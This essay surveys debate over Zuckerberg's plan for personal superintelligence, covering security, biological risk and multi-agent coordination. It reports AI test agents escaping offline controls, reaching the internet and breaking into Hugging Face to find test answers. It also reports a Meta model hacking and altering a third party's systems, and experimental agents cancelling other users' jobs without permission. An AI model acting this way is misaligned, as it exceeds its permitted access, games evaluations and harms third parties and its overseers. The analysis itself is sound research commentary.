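Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, who studies media innovation at the University of Oslo, thinks Zuckerberg is wrong to plan around individuals. In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026), an essay for the online magazine Tech Policy Press, he objects that the plan treats society as billions of separate people, each with an assistant pursuing private goals. Climate change, pandemics and war require people to decide and act together. Schools, hospitals and trustworthy information also depend on obligations that no individual can meet alone.

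A shortage of school places illustrates his point. If every parent in a town has a brilliant AI agent working to get their child into the best school, the school still has the same number of places. The agents' efforts cancel out, and the town still needs another good school. Building one is a political decision, though agents could help people argue for it and organize. Zuckerberg might say that empowered individuals will do this, but he leaves it to happen by itself.

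Brandtzaeg also worries about what he and his colleagues call "AI individualism". People used to get much of their everyday advice and help from neighbours, colleagues and friends of friends. A chatbot can now give the same help at any hour, and the user owes nothing in return. He accepts that this can be vital for isolated people, but fears that a population with private agents will stop maintaining the loose ties a society depends on. He cites research linking heavy chatbot use with loneliness, but this gives his argument only limited support, because loneliness could also lead people to use chatbots more.

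Like Zuckerberg, he rejects a single central superintelligence. But he calls Zuckerberg's alternative an "illusion of decentralization", because a handful of companies would still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. He wants citizens to decide together which kinds of AI should be public goods. A weakness of this proposal, which Zuckerberg would point out, is that a public body that supplies everyone's AI also holds a great deal of power, and not every public body is democratic.

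Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, questions who would really get the free agent. Writing in the same magazine, Austin (2026), in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, points out that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home and a third of the world's people have no internet access. He also doubts that an assistant funded by advertising would give impartial advice. Zuckerberg promises agents that share each person's values, and Austin asks about people who value harassment or want to oppress a minority. Meta's rules still restrict bullying on Facebook, though Austin thinks the company has weakened its rules on hate speech. Nobody enforces these rules on people who have downloaded one of Meta's open models.

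Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had already made a related objection to Zuckerberg's 2025 letter. Adler wrote, as Futurism reported, that if everyone gets superintelligence, business owners get it too, and they "will personally choose to automate others' work". Zuckerberg speaks as if the ways individuals want to be empowered were all compatible, but an employer and an employee may want opposite things from the same tool. Automation could therefore follow even if Meta doesn't aim for it.

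Of those who replied, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore examined the word "everyone" most closely. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidized access to Facebook in developing countries as a matter of social and economic rights. In their view, Facebook benefited most. UN investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar, and in 2022 it helped spread election disinformation in the Philippines.

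Trajano and Luyt argue that a platform growing quickly with poor moderation creates conditions in which harm can spread. They don't claim that cheap access caused the harm. Meta could create similar conditions with AI agents if it signed up people in a new country long before it had staff who understood the local language and politics.

They also think that, to have access, a country needs chips, electricity, skills and working institutions as well as a free app. Singapore has most of these, but some of its neighbours don't. A model that is free in Jakarta may still reflect the languages and assumptions of the places that produced its training data, which is why Singapore has developed SEA-LION, a family of models built around the region's languages and cultures.

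Zuckerberg's passages on foreign policy strengthen this objection. He writes on Meta's website that the best way to get leading AI systems that encode "our values" is "to distribute our systems widely", yet he also promises agents that share each user's values. These promises may seem the same to an American reader, but a reader in Vietnam or Malaysia may reasonably wonder which applies when they conflict.

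### Motive and vagueness

Many commentators focused more on Zuckerberg than on his argument. Jason Koebler, in 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence*, writes that Zuckerberg publishes such essays to serve his company and that this one defends Meta against a backlash. He also criticizes the argument itself, saying that Zuckerberg ignores how people use agents now. His best example is an Australian whose agent got him into gym classes by hacking the booking system and cancelling other people's places. Under Zuckerberg's definition of alignment, that agent served its user's goal and failed only by crossing a legal boundary.

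The Week's *Meta* (2026) collects two more replies of this kind. Russell Brandom of TechCrunch argued that the harms people associate with Facebook contribute to their anxiety about AI, so Zuckerberg is a poor choice to calm it. Dave Lee of Bloomberg argued that Meta lacks a closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one.

Economics gives Lee's point some support. A company with the best model can charge a lot for it, so it loses more income by giving the weights away than a company with the fourth-best model would. By releasing its model, the lower-ranked company pushes down the price its rivals can charge, gets free improvements from outside programmers and becomes more attractive to researchers. Meta also earns nearly all its money from advertising, so cheap AI hurts it less than it hurts a company that depends on selling AI. The same reasoning applies to the leaders. Bernoff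 observes in *Why I don't trust Mark Zuckerberg and his "AI future for everyone"* that a leader like OpenAI wants to restrict access.

Newton applies the charge to particular policies. Faster permits for data centres would help Meta's plans to rent out computing power. Controls on chip exports would hold back the Chinese companies that compete with its open models. Looser rules on training data would help Meta defend against lawsuits by writers and artists, and legal protection for distillation would let it learn from stronger rivals' models. Zuckerberg's positions mostly fit the charge, but he also opposes restricting Americans' access to foreign open models, which compete directly with Meta's.

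Meta's financial interest in the argument doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Whether many agents would restrain one another depends on how agents and institutions behave, not on Meta's share price. If self-interest were enough to refute an argument, it would also refute Amodei's plan for testing models, since strict tests may suit a lab that is already ahead and can afford them. Masnick, for example, thinks Zuckerberg is acting out of self-interest and is also right about open models.

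Motive does matter where readers have to take Zuckerberg's word, as with his story about the unnamed model that refused to help a school and his assurances about the privacy of Muse. It also helps predict what Meta will do when its principles conflict with its profits. If Meta favours openness because it is behind, it should become less open as it catches up. If Zuckerberg means what he writes, Meta should keep releasing strong models even when it could make more money by keeping them to itself. Its record so far doesn't settle the matter. Meta had less to lose from openness while it was trailing, yet it still closed Muse Spark in April. Muse Wonder is a better test because it is near the front, so Meta has more to lose by releasing it.

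Some critics call the essay vague. Benedict Collins, in TechRadar's *I read Mark Zuckerberg's 'The Future is for Everyone' AI manifesto*, complains that Zuckerberg leaves superintelligence undefined while presenting Meta as its only safe steward. Breaking Static's *Meta's Manifesto Mistake* dismisses the essay as general statements that few people would disagree with, though the essay annoyed many people.

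On his personal website, Jeremy Daly notes that Meta's costs grew 55% in the second quarter and its operating margin fell from 43% to 31%. He argues that Meta could not justify spending on that scale with better-targeted advertisements, but could justify any amount with superintelligence for every person on Earth. Daly adds that Zuckerberg rejects the other labs' pessimism but still believes that superintelligence is near and that one system could overpower everyone, two beliefs that make the pessimism plausible.

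Without a definition, Meta can call whatever it sells personal superintelligence, and nobody can prove otherwise. But several of Zuckerberg's promises are specific enough to check. He committed Meta to offering a free version of its agent and a private mode that even Meta can't see into, giving independent directors power over the safety criteria for releases, and using the significant majority of its compute for people's own goals. The compute promise will be the hardest for outsiders to verify.

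### Supporters and Zuckerberg's replies

Some of the friendliest responses came from the press. Shimabukuro reports that Breitbart praised the essay as a rebuke to Silicon Valley's pessimists, and that Fox Business and several other outlets mostly repeated its promises. Among people who work on AI or technology policy, support was more often conditional. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*, a typical example, holds that the aspiration "deserves support" but objects that access is not power. Lane and Masnick took much the same position.

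Other business leaders shared Zuckerberg's suspicion of the leading labs, though they had reached it separately. Battelle places the July op-ed alongside recent warnings from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Alex Karp of Palantir against trusting the frontier labs with the power they were gaining. On the pace of development, Quiroz-Gutierrez puts Zuckerberg closest to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells chips to these companies, so Huang has a clear interest in the debate.

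Zuckerberg gained some practical influence in Washington. Yank-Jacobs reports that Zuckerberg wrote the AI safety statement that the heads of the labs signed at the White House in September. President Trump called the statement "morally binding", while Yank-Jacobs calls it toothless. The episode suggests that the administration was receptive to Zuckerberg's preference for voluntary responsibility, at least in September. A few weeks earlier, Newton had reached the opposite conclusion from the government's restrictions on powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

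The best case for Zuckerberg's side starts from a premise many of his critics accept, that people who can't inspect or run an AI system have to trust whoever does. A lab that decides a model is too dangerous to release usually keeps it and can go on using it. Zuckerberg pressed this point in the September interview, telling Heath that some labs were training more advanced models "and then not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*. He also said that people, not "so-called experts sitting at a small number of labs", should decide what their AI works on.

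Both sides can cite the July break-in at Hugging Face. Nolan reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was an unreleased research system, which OpenAI said it had never intended for the public. As Zuckerberg would expect, keeping the model inside a lab didn't contain it. But distributing AI more fairly wouldn't have prevented the break-in either, because the failure came before there was anything to distribute. Newton's question about control has to be answered for models still in the lab as well as for those the public uses.

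Zuckerberg conceded a little in the interview, saying "it's not that everything we do is open source either". He offered users of a hosted agent a very large free allowance and a promise of privacy, but he didn't concede that they have less power than people with their own copies.

Zuckerberg again pointed to incentives in answering the people who put control first. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) summarizes his September post as claiming that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards. Later that month he repeated that demand would push companies to make their products safe, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Neither safeguard would help much after an engineered pandemic, the kind of case Newton had in mind.

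In October Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang made the case again in *Muse Wonder*, an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026) that included a segment on why AI won't be "winner-take-all". If Zuckerberg is right, Meta has less reason to fear being shut out of the market. But the single all-powerful superintelligence he warns about also looks less likely, unless AI self-improvement follows different rules from ordinary competition. He can hold both views, but he needs to explain when each applies.

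### Where they disagree

Some of the dispute is about values. People who fear tyranny more than accidents will accept more risk to keep AI out of a few hands, and people with the opposite fear will accept more central control. Evidence can narrow that gap without closing it. The following questions depend more on facts:

- When attackers and defenders get the same AI at the same time, who gains more? Zuckerberg and Lane expect open models to strengthen computer security. Newton doubts that this helps against a catastrophic attack, and an answer for software may not hold for biology.
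- Will agents that serve different people restrain one another? They might instead share the same faults, escape their users' control or make existing conflicts worse.
- Can a lab slow down by itself once AI is helping to build its successors? Zuckerberg said in September that every lab can. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* think that labs need outside help to do it together.
- Does an agent on Meta's computers add more to the user's power or to Meta's? Goertzel, Brandtzaeg and the Lowy Institute's contributors all suspect the second. The answer turns on what Meta can see, what it can change and how easily a user can leave.
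- Who should decide that a model is too dangerous to release, and what may the lab do with it afterwards? Zuckerberg wants company boards to approve the safety criteria and governments to have early access without a power to delay. Amodei wants independent tests that can block a release.
- Who will benefit if the plan works? Adler expects employers to use their agents to replace workers, Austin expects people without good internet access to miss out, and Zuckerberg expects more businesses and more jobs.

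## If everyone has the same AI, do attackers or defenders gain?

A new tool can shift the offence–defence balance, which is how much effort an attacker needs to do harm compared with how much a defender needs to prevent it. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to favour defence as long as everyone has it, for two main reasons. He says defenders such as the police will have more compute than criminals, so they will get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". He also argues that giving people strong security tools will protect "the long tail of systems", the many small ones that no large security team looks after.

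Zuckerberg could be right about software but wrong about biology. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy and can reach millions of users within a day. Companies can often restore damaged systems from backups. A program also has a limited number of flaws, so a good enough defender could in principle remove them all. Defenders have none of these advantages in protecting the human body. Vaccines are slow to make and deliver, and deaths can't be reversed. On the other hand, AI can supply nearly everything a hacker needs, while a bioterrorist also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

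### Twenty flaws

Suppose a system has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the defender has a 95% chance of finding and fixing each flaw in time, independently of the others. The chance of fixing all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the defender will usually leave a way in. If the defender's chance of fixing each flaw rises to 99%, the chance of fixing all of them rises to about 82%, and at 99.9% it is about 98%.

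Those figures assume that attackers find every flaw the defender misses. Without AI, they might find only half. Each flaw then lets someone in with a probability of 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, and the system stays safe about 60% of the time. Now suppose both sides get the same AI. Attackers stop missing anything, and the defender improves by a little or by a lot:

| | Chance of fixing each flaw in time | Share of remaining flaws that attackers find | Chance of no break-in |
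|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 0.95 | Half | 60% |
| Both have it, repair improves a little | 0.97 | All | 54% |
| Both have it, repair improves a lot | 0.99 | All | 82% |

In the middle row, the defender has better tools than before but is less safe. Equal tools therefore don't determine who gains, because the defender gains only by fixing nearly all flaws. Making most of the world's code secure, as Zuckerberg hopes, may not be enough, since a defender who fixes 95% of flaws can still end up less safe.

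A fix also does nothing until somebody installs it. Suppose the defender's AI produces each fix in time with a probability of 0.999, but the system's owner installs each one in time with a probability of only 0.95. The chance that all 20 flaws are fixed in time drops from 98% to 35%. If a single update carries all 20 fixes, the owner has only one deadline to meet, and the chance is about 93%. Automatic updates may therefore do as much for security as an AI that finds flaws. Installing a fix quickly matters most just after it comes out, because attackers can get clues about the flaw from the fix.

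### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face bears on both of Zuckerberg's reasons. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they got around the controls, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. The effort did not improve their scores. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved.

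Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its investigators linked it to Hugging Face the next day. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging unauthorized messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what those messages meant.

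The July attack counts against the idea that defenders will have more compute. The attacking agents were running on OpenAI's computers, and the victim was a much smaller company. Even with all its compute and unreleased models, OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

Zuckerberg's second reason has better support. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring alerted the company to the incident. The company then tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. So Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company.

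Zuckerberg cites the case as one where a company used open models "to patch vulnerabilities", but Hugging Face describes using the model for forensic work, such as reconstructing what the intruders had done and which passwords and keys they had touched. The case still supports his broader argument, because restrictions on commercial models hindered a victim during an emergency while the attacking agents were working under reduced safeguards. It also supports his opposition to banning foreign open models, since Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 is Chinese.

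Hugging Face itself drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". AI companies could also give vetted defenders less restricted versions of their models. By August, according to Platformer, OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to selected defenders, and Anthropic had run a similar programme with its Mythos model. This gives defenders a head start that equal access doesn't. But the AI company decides who counts as a defender, and the small operators in Zuckerberg's long tail are the least likely to be approved.

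Any head start may be short. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face.

### Meta's own incident

On 5 August, five days before the essay appeared, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Irregular, a company that runs security tests for Meta, had misconfigured the test environment and accidentally given the model internet access. The news site The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal systems. Irregular told Reuters that the incident did not involve an escape from a sealed environment or "a sophisticated cyber action".

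Irregular's description fits the model's test results. In Meta's evaluation report, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 93% on one set of hacking exercises, up from 65% for the version released in April. But it scored only 0.8% on ExploitGym, the much harder test that OpenAI's agents were attempting in July, compared with 14.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If The Information was right about the model, a model that was weak by the leading labs' standards could still break into a real company. Muse Spark's weakness is reassuring, but many systems in the long tail are probably no better defended than the victim's.

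Nobody at Meta or OpenAI wanted these attacks. Zuckerberg proposes that labs help law enforcement "identify bad actors attempting to misuse their systems", but these cases had no bad actor to identify. The usual picture of criminals against security teams leaves out accidents by people running powerful agents for ordinary reasons. Wider access would mean more such people, and most would know less than Meta does about containing an agent.

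Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, quotes Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who was surprised that the three labs had not monitored their agents in real time. A Meta spokesperson promised a "full retrospective". Two days after the disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Zuckerberg asking when Meta first noticed the attack, whether its staff had watched the tests as they ran, and whether any Meta model had done something similar before. Her letter set a 7 September deadline for a reply (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

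### The PHP flaws

The best evidence for Zuckerberg's view of software came in October. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs on some 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that together let a stranger run code on almost any server using the language. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the security firm Calif had found a critical flaw in PHP in August, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI paid for. A team at Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later, also with AI's help. OpenAI presented the case as proof that AI can help defenders find such flaws before criminals do.

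Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws had been in the code for more than a decade. Researchers came across several worrying bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so the bugs stayed. Zuckerberg argues that open-source systems are more secure because more people can look for weaknesses in them. Anyone could read PHP's code throughout that decade, but human readers didn't see the danger until two teams using AI found it within weeks of each other.

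Their success is also a warning, because a criminal group with the same models might have found the flaw too. Calif says it used only generally available models and no special tools. It adds that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model, so giving everyone the same AI would not make everyone equally good at finding flaws. But some attackers also know PHP's history. As AI makes it more common for different groups to find the same flaw, defenders can rely less on it staying secret while they prepare the fix.

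In this case the secret leaked, according to *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the fixes. With no fix available yet, British and EU cybersecurity agencies advised organizations to take systems offline, and many websites became unavailable.

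The delay in the worked example began after the fixes came out. Attempts to exploit the flaws soon became widespread, Arghire writes, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Some had no official fix to install because, as Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes, the maintainers no longer support versions 8.1 and older. Servers running those versions are in the long tail that Zuckerberg wants to protect. Finding the flaws faster doesn't help their owners unless someone also updates or replaces the software.

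Even so, the disaster that many people feared didn't happen. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by 26 October, but nobody had reported mass break-ins. Whittaker concluded that defenders had largely averted a wave of hacks. In December, Irei (2026) still asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The quiet month could mean that the defence worked or that the flaws were harder to use than people thought. Either way, defenders still needed to switch websites off, despite about two months' warning from Calif's discovery.

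### Taking attack knowledge out of a model

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a compromise between releasing everything and withholding the model. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

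The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Much of the skill needed to break software is also needed to write and repair it, so a company can't remove a model's ability to attack software without damaging its ability to build and fix it. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough hardware and expertise can train the missing material back in. By early December, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index.

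For software, the compromise may also remove knowledge that defenders need. Hugging Face needed a model that understood attacks to investigate one. Removing dangerous knowledge might work better in biology, where the most dangerous knowledge is a smaller and more separate part of what a useful model has to know.

### Biology

Zuckerberg's defense against biological and chemical weapons relies mainly on controlling materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling "the spread of knowledge", and on faster cures. He would adjust the strategy if harm appeared.

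Meta found evidence of this risk in its own tests. Under its safety framework, a model is "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to a threat that leads to catastrophe. Muse Spark 1.1 reached that level for chemistry and biology when Meta tested it without safeguards, and Meta could not rule out the same for cybersecurity. Meta rated the risk with safeguards "moderate or lower" and released the model. The safeguards include refusing dangerous questions and monitoring what users do over time for suspicious patterns. When people run their own copies of a model, Meta can't monitor how they use it, and they can train it to stop refusing. The private mode that Zuckerberg promises would make monitoring harder in the hosted version too.

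Trials have had mixed results on whether a model can help an amateur carry out an attack. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. About 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

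In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but their data were also consistent with no benefit or with a factor of more than two.

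Together, the trials suggest that AI made it much easier to know what to do before it made it much easier to do it. This supports Zuckerberg's emphasis on physical controls. But the laboratory trial tested beginners, and it used models from mid-2025, which were far less capable than today's. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge might gain much more from AI, and there are many more trained biologists than experts in any one dangerous virus.

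Controls on materials are the strongest of Zuckerberg's proposals, because they work whichever AI an attacker uses, even after the instructions have spread. But they depend on suppliers recognizing dangerous orders, and AI may make that harder. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 63 on the "screening evasion" test in Meta's evaluation, up from 54 for the version released three months earlier. Suppliers in every country that sells the materials would have to improve their checks at least as fast as models get better at evading them.

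Faster cures would also help with natural diseases, so they are worth having in any case. But Covid-19 shows that much of the delay can come after a vaccine is designed. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. Regulators authorized the first vaccines that December, after countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths. Zuckerberg is right to look at the approval process, where superintelligence alone would save little time. Even a process three times as fast would give an engineered virus several months to spread.

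The promise to adjust is the weakest part. Adjusting suits frequent, small harms such as online fraud, because defenders can learn from each case and society survives it. But as Newton objects in Platformer, one engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone adjusted. A long period without such a pandemic would be only weak evidence of safety. If the chance of one were 2% a year, there would still be a 67% chance of seeing none in 20 years. Zuckerberg points out that bad actors have rarely made harmful compounds in past decades, but for most of that time they had no capable AI to help them.

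Restrictions also have drawbacks. A model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to people developing vaccines, and Zuckerberg is right that slower science would mean more deaths. But he assumes that a company can release a model openly and still adjust it later, which isn't true for the most dangerous knowledge. A company can change a hosted model overnight once it sees a problem, but it can't recall downloaded copies, so it has to make any adjustment for biological risk before releasing an open model.

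## Can agents that each serve one person keep one another in check?

Zuckerberg writes on Meta's website that he expects billions of personal agents to "check and compete with each other in the ways our natural economy behaves". Most of their work would be booking, buying, scheduling and haggling for people who want different things, rather than anything to do with attacks. Even if every agent is loyal to its user, the overall result may be bad. Some people's agents may be much stronger than others'. And agents that look loyal may share the same faults, or may be pursuing something other than their users' interests.

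### Loyal agents, poor results

Suppose two researchers share a computer that can run two jobs overnight. Each has an urgent job worth 12 to them and a less urgent one worth 9. If their agents submit more than two jobs, the computer picks two at random. Each agent can submit only the urgent job or both jobs. The table gives the value each researcher can expect, with A's figure first:

| | B's agent submits one job | B's agent submits both |
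|---|---|---|
| A's agent submits one job | 12, 12 | 8, 14 |
| A's agent submits both | 14, 8 | 10.5, 10.5 |

With three jobs in the queue, each has a two-in-three chance of running. The researcher with two jobs expects 2/3 × (12 + 9) = 14, and the other expects 2/3 × 12 = 8. With four jobs, each has a one-in-two chance, so each researcher expects 10.5.

A loyal agent submits both jobs whatever the other agent does. Its researcher gets 14 instead of 12 if the other agent submits one job, and 10.5 instead of 8 if the other submits both. Both researchers then get 10.5 when they could have had 12. B's agent can't restrain A's by retaliating, since it can only retaliate by submitting more jobs. A limit of one job each would solve the problem if someone enforced it. So would a fee of 10 for each job that runs, because nobody would pay 10 to run a job worth 9.

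Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested larger versions of this situation with five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. They wrote 77 scenarios in which several people shared something that could not satisfy them all. In some runs a single agent served everyone. In others each person had their own agent, and the agents could send one another messages. The researchers usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings were:

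| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent per user | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget too small for all their jobs | Share of the best achievable value | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for adding code to a project before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 81% | 92% |
| The calendar of a fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% |

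In the remaining setting, groups of 4 to 16 people shared a restaurant order or a travel booking, and one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Greed of the kind in the payoff table explains only part of this. In one computing scenario, four users had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, but a budget of only 100 million. Somebody had to decide which jobs mattered most, but many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also spent much of the budget on jobs that never finished.

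Agents running on the OpenAI and Alibaba models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Individual users would have most reason to resent this behaviour, even though it helped the group.

In the restaurant and travel scenarios, the special request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the message in view when it ordered in only 47–67% of runs, depending on the model. In 58% of the Opus 5 teams' runs, at least one agent made an unfounded claim about a person, according to Opus 5, which the researchers also used to judge the transcripts.

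Many of these failures look more like bad teamwork than conflict, and better software could prevent them. When the researchers blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% without the block. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's rate.

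These fixes need somebody with authority over the shared system. A clinic can set rules for its own calendar, but often nobody is in charge of a resource that strangers' agents compete for. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the technical standards that let agents connect to a service, pay for it and prove their identity. None of those standards determines who gets a resource when many agents request it.

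The experiments don't support the case for one central superintelligence, because the single agent knew what everyone wanted and had nothing to gain by cheating them. Zuckerberg worries that whoever controls a central AI will use it for themselves, and a simulated clinic can't test that. But the results do count against his claim that competing interests "naturally" lead to good outcomes, since the agents did well when someone had designed the rules.

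### Cheaper bargaining

Some writers expect personal agents to make cooperation much easier. They build on the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that people with clear legal rights would bargain their way to an efficient result if bargaining cost nothing. In practice, finding the other parties, working out what they want and drawing up a deal often costs more than the deal is worth. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued in the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that agents could do this work cheaply enough to make many more such deals possible.

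Suppose a bar earns an extra $120 a night by playing loud music after eleven, and each of its 40 neighbours would pay up to $5 a night for quiet. Quiet is worth $200 to them in total, so they could pay the bar to turn the music down and everyone would gain. Today nobody would organize 40 people for the sake of a few dollars each, but their agents could do it in a minute.

Agents are already good at two-party deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a test of nine models on supply contracts, agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. Agents can also find deals that people miss. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), people traded in small groups with AI help, and the AI's proposals created more total value than people's own. People who used the AI only as an adviser often changed or ignored its suggestions and lost some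 of the benefit.

The deal with the bar is harder because it has 40 parties on one side. Suppose each neighbour's agent offers $4, for a total of $160. Any one agent could pretend its user doesn't mind the noise. The other 39 would still offer $156, the bar would still accept, and the user would get the quiet for free. If eleven agents do this, the offer drops to $116 and the deal fails. This is the same problem as with the two researchers. A perfectly loyal agent has a reason to lie, and easy communication doesn't remove that reason.

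Some evidence suggests that delegation can help even with problems like this. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), people chose one of five simple programs to play for them in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Delegating increased cooperation, plausibly because people had to settle on a policy beforehand and couldn't give in to temptation halfway through. But these programs followed fixed rules, whereas a superintelligent agent would look for a way to benefit from everyone else's contributions unless its user or maker told it not to.

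Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a much worse group failure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies hand more and more of their management to AI because those that hold back lose business. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, faster than people can follow. Eventually these companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland. Each system does roughly what its company built it to do, and no single company could stop the process by withdrawing, because competitors would take its place.

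*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, similarly argues that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of what people do, those institutions will have less reason to serve people. This could happen gradually, without any AI seizing power or disobeying its owner.

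Zuckerberg would answer that people who direct superintelligent agents will be more useful than ever, so institutions will still need them. If he is right, Kulveit's argument is much weaker. But if the agents could do the same work without people directing them, each person would have an excellent assistant and very little bargaining power. A government that gets its revenue from oil can often ignore its citizens, and one that gets it from data centres might be able to do the same.

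Neither Critch nor Kulveit tested these arguments, and their scenarios require governments to fail to intervene for years while things get visibly worse. Governments have sometimes acted in time, as when they banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They have been much slower with climate change, where polluters keep the benefits of pollution while everyone shares the harm. Billions of agents could help people campaign for rules to prevent such harm, but they could also help every company that wants to avoid those rules.

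### Stronger and weaker agents

Zuckerberg's courtroom example depends on both sides having equally good lawyers, which his mix of free and paid agents wouldn't guarantee. Experiments in which agents bargain over prices give some idea of how much a difference in agent quality matters.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Compared with negotiations in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, then a strong model, buyers with weaker models paid 1–2% more when they faced DeepSeek-R1, and sellers with weaker models took in 7–14% less. Some models also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B did so most often, going over its user's budget in about 12% of cases. These models are now old, and the price comparison uses 39 negotiations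 that every pair of models completed.

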